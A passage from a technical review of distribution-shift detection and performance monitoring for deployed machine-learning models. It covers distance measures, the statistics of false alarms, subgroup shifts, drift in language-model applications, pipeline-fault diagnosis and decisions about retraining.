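Shifting or rescaling the readings therefore shifts or rescales the forecast in the same way. Suppose the last three readings at a sensor are 40, 50 and 60 vehicles, the model forecasts 55, and the true count is 58. If every reading, including the true count, is 100 higher, the model forecasts 155 and the true count is 158. The error is three vehicles both times, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new readings is 100. Increasing b, the amount added to each reading, increases this distance without limit and leaves the error unchanged.

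A change of scale can even increase the distance while reducing the error. If traffic with an average of 200 vehicles halves everywhere, the distance is 100 and the model's absolute error also halves. The error falls only because there is less traffic, and it is unchanged as a share of traffic.

The released models behave almost exactly as the proof predicts. When Bishi and colleagues doubled real readings, Chronos-2's forecasts doubled exactly. When they added 1,000 to the readings, its error changed by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding. For TimesFM, which standardises slightly differently, the deviations were below one part in a million.

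The proof covers only changes that affect the history and the outcome alike. A new sensor on a busier road could be such a change, but a weekend isn't, because the 128 hours before any weekend forecast in San Diego include at least 80 hours of weekday traffic. Off-peak forecasts likewise follow histories that include peak hours. The proof shows that error need not rise with distance, but it doesn't fully explain why error failed to do so in these tests.

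The distance also ignores the order of the readings, which a forecaster depends on, and this second weakness probably matters more for Saturdays. If each day's readings were reversed, the distance would be zero, but a model that had learned the usual daily pattern could fail badly. This may also be why calculating the distance on standardised readings didn't help.

### How much nine shifts can show

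After averaging the two models, the Spearman correlation between distance and change in error across the nine shifts was −0.47. Larger shifts tended to go with smaller losses of accuracy, but chance could easily account for this (p = 0.20). With nine points, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and these nine are not fully independent because they come from only three networks.

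The negative sign may also come from the choice of error measure. Off-peak and weekend traffic is often lighter or steadier, which lowers the absolute error for any forecaster. When Bishi and colleagues measured skill relative to the average of past readings, the correlation was 0.02. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third, but its error relative to traffic volume rose by 63%. The largest distance in San Diego was therefore a correct warning only for planners who care about percentage error rather than the number of vehicles.

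The San Diego weekend failure is better supported than the correlation, since those weekends also showed the largest loss of skill. When the researchers resampled whole days, the increase in Chronos-2's error ranged from 13% to 45%. The range for TimesFM was −2% to 20%, so it is uncertain whether that model failed. The result for San Diego's other location changed sign when they grouped the sensors differently.

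Bishi and colleagues acknowledge that traffic data and two models can't show that distance fails for every forecaster that standardises its input. Their results refute the rule that the largest distance goes with the worst failure, but they don't rule out a useful average relation. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.02 from nine points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, which includes the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues reported.

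### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from the range of shifts. Suppose accuracy falls by one point for each unit of distance, and other causes add scatter with a standard deviation of five points. The correlation will be about −0.94 across datasets spread evenly over distances from 0 to 50, but only about −0.28 across periods within one deployment spread evenly from 0 to 5, even though the relation is the same. A correlation across 30 unrelated collections is therefore weak evidence of whether distance can rank the ordinary changes at one hospital or on one road network.

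Bishi and colleagues suggest that Chen and colleagues found a correlation because unrelated datasets differ greatly in level and scale. This can only be part of the explanation, because Chen and colleagues rescaled every dataset to run from 0 to 1 before measuring anything. Differences in difficulty between the datasets seem at least as likely a cause.

The difference between artificial and natural shifts explains most of the disagreement over images. Deng and Zheng found their correlation of −0.91 on altered copies of the same photographs. Much of that correlation disappears on photographs from other sources, as shown by their Caltech result and the errors that Guillory and colleagues reported.

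It also matters whether researchers measure distance on raw inputs or on a model's internal features. Features should work better, because a network discards some of the detail that doesn't affect its answers. But an operator can't reuse a feature-distance threshold from another model. Guillory and colleagues found that Fréchet distance looked almost unrelated to lost accuracy when they pooled all 12 networks, but much more closely related within a single one. Using features also doesn't prevent mismatches between distance and lost accuracy, since Xie and colleagues found theirs in feature distances.

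None of these studies measured distance on a forecasting model's internal features. *DISC* (2026) compares ten similarity measures for time-series datasets, including some that account for the order of readings. It tests whether the measures' usefulness varies with the model and the task, and on present evidence it probably does.

Distance is somewhat useful for predicting loss of accuracy when the shifts are large and of a kind the operator has already seen with labels. There is no good evidence that it can rank natural shifts within one deployment, and the traffic results give some reason to doubt it. Confidence has done better on natural photographs, but none of these studies compared the two on the ordinary changes within a single deployment.

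### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would follow at least a classifier, a forecaster and a perception component, each fixed and in its own operating context, through many natural shifts. For each shift, the researchers would label a random sample of inputs and measure the component's risk with a loss chosen in advance. They would also calculate the difference of confidences and distances on both the raw inputs and the component's features.

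Nine shifts are far too few to test reliably whether the size of a shift correlates with the loss of accuracy. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of nine independent shifts would detect it only about 40% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 20 shifts, or about 85 if the true correlation were 0.3. Measuring an accuracy of around 90% to within three percentage points takes roughly 400 labels per shift, so 85 shifts would require about 34,000 labels for each classifier. Forecasters are much easier to study because the outcomes they predict become known without labelling, and traffic records from many cities could supply the shifts.

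The researchers would fit each method on the earlier shifts and use it to predict accuracy on the later ones, so that no method could benefit from hindsight. They would also train a new model on data from each shift. If the new model did just as badly as the old one, the old model had lost accuracy because the data had become harder, not because they were unfamiliar.

The study would report the error of each prediction and how often each method missed a loss beyond the stated tolerance, as well as the correlation. If, for most components, distance predicted the later losses nearly as well as confidence did, operators would have good reason to rank their alarms by the size of the shift. If distance did no better than assuming that accuracy never changes, they could not use the size of a shift to estimate the loss.

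## What an alarm, or its absence, tells an operator

Even when an operator can't infer the loss of accuracy from the size of a shift, she can see whether the monitor has raised an alarm. She can interpret an alarm as a doctor interprets a positive test result, by considering how common losses of accuracy are, how often the monitor detects them, and how often it raises an alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen.

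### The monitor as a diagnostic test

A hypothetical component suffers a harmful shift in 2% of weeks. Its monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of the others. The table shows what to expect over 1,000 weeks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful weeks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other weeks | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All weeks | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Harm is present in 16 of the 114 weeks with an alarm, or 14%, and in 4 of the 886 weeks without one, or about 0.45%. Harm is seven times as likely in a week with an alarm as in the average week, but six alarms in seven are false. The weeks without an alarm look very safe mainly because harm is rare. An operator who had no monitor and assumed that every week was fine would be right 98% of the time.

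Benign shifts can easily cause most of the false alarms. Suppose the inputs changed harmlessly in 90 of the 980 other weeks, the monitor detected all 90 changes, and chance caused the other eight alarms. A better statistical test could remove those eight, but that would raise the 14% only to 15%. A monitor that ignored 80 of the 90 benign shifts would raise it to 47%. Existing monitors ignore a much smaller share of benign shifts. In its main experiment, CALD with TabICL raised an alarm on 95% of harmful shifts and 43% of benign ones. If benign shifts were ten times as common as harmful ones, only about 18% of the shifts it flagged would be harmful.

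The chance of harm in a silent week depends on how much harm the monitor misses, and it cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If half of the harmful weeks involved such a shift, the chance of harm in a silent week would be about 1%, even if the monitor detected all the others. If all of them did, the chance would be 2%, the same as the overall rate.

An alarm from the same monitor is more likely to be correct when harm is more common. If 20% of weeks are harmful, as they might be just after a hospital replaces its scanners, a week with an alarm has a 67% chance of being harmful, and a week without one still has a 5% chance. But the operator of a new component has no past failures to estimate any of these rates from.

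*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* reports one laboratory's alarm record for a neural network that helps find leftover leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow. In six months, 26 of 874 samples triggered an input alert, mostly because of individual outliers. The laboratory declares drift only if at least five samples from one day deviate in the same direction, which never happened. This rule sensibly separates odd samples from a changed population, but it is strict. With about seven samples per working day, a change that pushed a third of all samples out of range would satisfy the rule on only about one day in 22.

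### Too much data, too little data and too many tests

With enough data, a test will detect a shift too small to matter. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in mean age is about four months. With 100,000 patients in the reference data and 100,000 recent ones, the standard error of the difference is √(2/100,000) ≈ 0.0045 standard deviations. The shift is more than four times as large, so a test at the 5% level will detect it 99% of the time. With 200 patients on each side, the standard error is 0.1, and the same test will raise an alarm 5.5% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed.

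The test can also miss shifts that might matter when samples are small. With 200 patients in each sample, it would miss a three-year change in average age about half the time. For this reason, Farhad and colleagues used power analysis in SafeML to choose a sample size, but an operator still has to decide which shifts are worth detecting.

Operators usually test many features. Fifty independent daily tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm on 92% of days, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92. A Bonferroni correction reduces this to about 5% of days, or 18 days a year, but makes each test less sensitive. With 200 patients in each sample, a feature must shift by 0.41 standard deviations, instead of 0.28, for an 80% chance of detection.

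Repeating one test on overlapping data has the opposite effect. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) simulated a monitor that runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the latest 100 observations whenever a new one arrives. They set the threshold to give each test a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. Consecutive windows share 99 of their 100 observations, so if one test raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. The average wait for a false alarm was 11 times longer than the intended 1,000 observations, and 72 times longer with a window of 500. Such a monitor also detects real shifts more slowly than the operator intended, and she can't tell how much more slowly. Sequential methods such as Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor are designed for repeated checks.

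### False alarms in five detectors

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with records from the Adult Income dataset, which has 14 features. Each day's batch came from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh then gradually raised the ages in the records over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, and counted the days on which each detector flagged the change. One of the five detectors, least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates the squared gap between two probability densities. The figures are averages over five runs, and the last two columns are for batches of 200.

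| Detector | False alarms in 30 days, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Drift days detected, 5 years | Drift days detected, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| Old-against-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
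| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

For the largest shift, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised its first alarm after two days on average, PSI after 2.6 days, and the classifier trained to tell old data from new after 6.4 days. MMD never detected the change in age, which Singh attributes to its default settings.

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200, but this cut-off may not apply to other data. By the chi-square approximation, with ten buckets and a batch of 100, a feature's PSI should exceed 0.2 by chance about 2% of the time. With 14 features, there should therefore be false alarms on about seven days in 30, not the 29 observed. Rare categories that disappear from small batches may explain the extra alarms.

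The low counts for the other tests may also be misleading. Singh says that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it. A single test at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, more than any of the three statistical tests gave, so the "uncorrected" results may come from stricter thresholds than those stated in the paper.

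Chance caused all of these false alarms. A live system would also raise false alarms for shifts that don't harm the model's accuracy. The study didn't measure whether the change in age affected any model's accuracy.

### Waiting for a window to fill

A larger batch makes a test more reliable but delays its result. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) studied this tradeoff for drones in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection and tested them on two others. Accuracy fell in every case. The smallest drop was from 97.9% to 93.3%, and the largest was from 98.2% to 84.4%.

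They then tested eight detectors from two open-source libraries on windows of 16, 32 or 64 shifted images. Larger windows generally improved detection, but much more for some detectors than for others. On the worst shift, the Cramér-von Mises test, which compares cumulative distributions, did well even with 16 images, while Hellinger distance usually missed it at that size.

Scores for single images need no window. In the same setting, six such scores took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, but they separated old from new images with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77. With thresholds set for a true-positive rate of 95%, their false-positive rates were 83% to 88%.

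Almansour and Tonguz timed only the detectors' computation, because the time needed to fill a window depends on the application. Filling the window can easily take longer than the computation. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and takes one photograph per second covers 240 metres while it fills a window of 16 photographs, and 960 metres while it fills a window of 64. Almansour and Tonguz also reported no false-alarm rate for windows without a shift, so an operator can't work out how likely an alarm at any of these window sizes is to indicate a real shift.

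### Shifts confined to a small group

A monitor that pools all inputs can miss a severe failure in a small group, even if it checks predictions against the correct answers. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, generated artificial loan applications and changed the approval rule for a random subgroup, such as applicants in a certain range of ages and salaries. In one example, a model's accuracy fell to zero for a subgroup that made up 2% of applicants, while overall accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

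One study tested four detectors that track a model's errors, on streams of 200 batches with 1,000 applicants each. All four were nearly perfect when the shift affected a subgroup that made up at least about 10% of applicants, but none was satisfactory for much smaller subgroups. False alarms didn't increase in those cases, so the operator would have seen no alarm.

Input monitors face a related difficulty when the current data come mostly from one group that was already in the reference data. No single input is then unusual, so out-of-distribution scores are useless. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated such shifts with 130,486 retinal images. They had trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It found 66% of the cases that needed referral,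 but this sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups. (The 50% comes from a group with only 261 test images.)

A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones was the best of the three shift detectors. The table compares the number of training images this classifier needed with the network's sensitivity in the group that became more common. Each test then used another 500 images.

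| Shift towards | Training images needed | Network's sensitivity in that group |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 100 | 54% |
| Patients with co-morbidities | 500 | 82% |
| Latin American patients | 2,000 | 66% |
| One sex | 30,000, for 79% detection | 66% for either sex |

The shifts towards patients with co-morbidities and towards White patients were equally easy to detect, but the first would have raised sensitivity and the second would have lowered it. The shift in sex was by far the hardest to detect and made no difference to sensitivity. Koch and colleagues suggest two explanations for these differences in detectability, neither of which is related to harm. Shifts towards rare groups may be easier to detect because they resemble a move to unfamiliar data, and a shift in sex may be hard to detect because sex isn't visible in a retinal image.

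Confidence monitors are not necessarily better here. Badea and colleagues point out that a model's output probabilities can stay nearly stable during a change that later causes failures in a subgroup. Monitoring each important group separately helps, but every extra monitor adds false alarms and leaves less data for each test.

### Monitoring language-model applications

The inputs to a language model are free text, so an operator must choose which features to compare. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model that marks online comments as toxic or not. Its general monitor compared the frequencies of short character sequences, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and an alarm threshold of 0.30. The distance between older comments and ones from 2017 was only 0.08, too low to raise an alarm. But the share of comments attacking people's identity rose by 3.3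 percentage points, and the share of comments that were toxic but missed by the model rose by 1.2 points.

In a harder test, Xin and colleagues used hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. The share of missed toxic comments rose by 13 points, but the distance was 0.28, still below the threshold. The model's average uncertainty rose enough to trigger an alarm, unlike in the milder test. The distance missed both shifts partly because of the threshold, which they treat as a choice for this experiment. A lower threshold would have caught both. The monitors that reacted to the milder shift used human labels for toxicity or identity attacks, which a live system often lacks.

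Many developers use a second language model to judge the first one's answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines monitors that combine cheap scores with a limited number of more reliable ones. In a simulated failure confined to certain topics, a monitor that pooled all topics missed the mild version every time and the severe version 68% of the time. With the same labelling budget, a monitor that treated each topic and scoring criterion separately missed the severe version 12% of the time. The cheap scores alone almost never revealed the failure, because it was designed not to show up in them.

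### Choosing the reference data

An alarm means that current inputs differ from the reference data, so how to interpret it depends on which data the operator chose. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that identifies skin lesions in patients of all ages. The mix of ages varies through the day, so any short run of recent patients differs from the training data, even though the model can handle every age. A clinic that compares each week with a whole year of data will get an alarm every flu season.

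The clinic could compare each January with the previous one. This removes the seasonal alarm but leaves less reference data. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest a more flexible approach in which the operator names a context, such as age or time of day, and the monitor ignores any difference that the context explains. But an expected change can still be harmful. If the lesion model often errs on older patients, a monitor that allows for age won't raise an alarm as they become more common. The operator should therefore exempt only changes for which she already has acceptable test results.

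She also has to decide when to update the reference data. If she compares each week with the week before, a feature that moves by 0.02 standard deviations a week will move by a full standard deviation in a year without any obvious weekly change. The monitor in *What Changed?* (2026) keeps its reference data until an alarm, then replaces them with data from after the shift. This prevents repeated alarms about the same change. But if nobody has checked the component on the new data, the absence of further alarms means only that the inputs still resemble data on which the component may be failing.

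The training data for many pretrained models aren't public, so the operator can instead compare current inputs with those from her own labelled tests. The absence of an alarm then suggests that the tests still represent current use, which is what she needs to know, though it doesn't show how closely the inputs resemble the training data. An input monitor also won't detect whether a provider has replaced the model behind an online service. She can check for that by regularly running a fixed set of inputs with known answers.

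Even when the training data are available, they are a poor reference for a monitor that uses the model's outputs. A model is often more confident on examples it was trained on, so ordinary new inputs could look like a shift. Cobb and Van Looveren advise using held-out data instead.

### Finding out what changed

The easiest explanation to check is usually a fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the component's inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, lists incorrect formats, missing values and corrupted data among the causes of failure in use. A music service, for example, might see a sudden fall in recorded listening. If people are listening less, more of them will probably cancel their subscriptions. But the software may instead have failed to match some users to their listening records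 and entered zeros. In that case those users are no more likely to cancel than before, and the remedy is to repair the software.

An operator who knows when the change began can look for a cause at that time, such as a software update or a new supplier. On artificial data streams, Farran's PITMonitor dated a sudden change to within 1.2 cases on average and a gradual one to within 6.8, but it works only when outcomes are available.

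Identifying which inputs shifted takes more data than detecting a shift. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), a simulated shift affected two of five categories. With 500 cases in each sample, the test clearly detected the shift, but the method identified exactly those two categories only 61% of the time. This rose to 83% with 1,000 cases and 98% with 5,000.

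Once the operator suspects a particular type of input, she can label more inputs of that type. If the type makes up 2% of all inputs, a random sample of 400 will contain only about eight of them. A hundred labels from that type alone would reveal a large rise in its error rate, and she can multiply the measured rate by 2% to estimate its contribution to the overall risk. She still needs some random labels from the other inputs, in case she suspects the wrong type.

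An alarm is much more informative when followed by a check on labelled data. In the invented case, the check might detect harm in 90% of harmful weeks and wrongly report it in 10% of other weeks. If the check finds harm after an alarm, the chance of harm rises from 14% to about 60%. If it finds none, the chance falls to about 2%, roughly the rate across all weeks. At 140 labels per check, checking after each of the 114 alarms would require about 16,000 labels per 1,000 weeks, compared with 140,000 for checking every week, but would miss the four harmful weeks without an alarm.

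### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Labels can take weeks to arrive. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose recreating the current conditions on old data whose correct answers are already known. Their method has five steps:

1. Compare the pipeline's own records for the two periods, such as how often it failed to find a user's profile.
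2. Reproduce each fault in the labelled reference data. If age is missing from 60% of current rows, delete it from a random 60% of the old rows and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old rows so that the features unaffected by the faults have their current distribution.
4. Run the component on these rows and compare its answers with the old labels. The result estimates its current performance.
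5. Repeat the test without one of the faults. The difference estimates how much repairing it would help.

Leest and colleagues separate population changes from pipeline faults because assuming the wrong cause can give a worse estimate of a model's performance than assuming no change. They showed this by estimating the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. When users' behaviour had changed, ordinary importance weighting, which assumes a population change, misestimated the score by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When a fault had replaced activity counts with zeros, importance weighting misestimated the score by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. The weighting had treated active users with missing records as inactive users likely to leave.

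The main experiments added simulated faults to real datasets whose populations also differed. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing. Optimal transport is a rival method that matches current rows to old ones and copies the old rows' labels.

| Method | Twelve TableShift tasks | Lost subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
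| Importance weighting on all features | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproduce both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both was the most accurate method for most datasets, faults and performance measures, but assuming no change did best for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values. Allowing for the current population also improved estimates of a repair's benefit in every reported comparison.

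The researchers then followed the subscriber model for 12 weeks with five simulated faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, the pipeline failed to find many users' profiles, but fixing this would barely have helped, while correcting the payment categories would have helped most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score. An engineer who repaired the most conspicuous fault first could therefore have wasted her time.

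These results depend on engineers identifying the faults correctly, and real faults may be harder to recognise or reproduce. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse the more of them the researchers left out. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled. That fall was in the data before the researchers added any faults, and its cause is unknown. If users with the same recorded behaviour had become more likely to leave, no test based on old labels could have revealed the change.

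### Restricting, retraining or carrying on

If recent labels show that the risk is within tolerance, the operator can keep using the component and add the labelled cases to the reference data. If only one group or type of input is affected, she can send those cases to a person and use the component for the rest. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate thresholds in advance for a warning and for stopping, and suspending the software when patients' safety is at risk. It also recommends having a plan to restore the previous version, and considering retraining only after an investigation has found the cause.

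Automatic retraining is risky because an alarm seldom identifies the cause. *What Changed?* tested detectors that track a model's errors, tuned where possible to raise no false alarms on unshifted data. The detectors still raised alarms under pure covariate shift, and the paper counts retraining, the usual response, as a mistake in that case. That judgment is too strict if the inputs have moved to a region where the model was always weak, because new examples from there could help. But if a pipeline fault caused the alarm, retraining would fit the model to the faulty data, and the model might then fail when someone repaired the pipeline.

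Xin and colleagues retrained their toxicity model on 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the model had misclassified them or was likely to. On comments written to fool classifiers, this raised the share of toxic comments it found from 71% to 85%. Retraining on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, raised it to 82%. The advantage over random selection is doubtful, because the paper also reports that the model trained on chosen comments missed slightly more toxic comments overall, which can't be true if both models were tested on the same data. The retrained model was right on only 60% of the comments written to fool classifiers, so a moderator would still have to review them.
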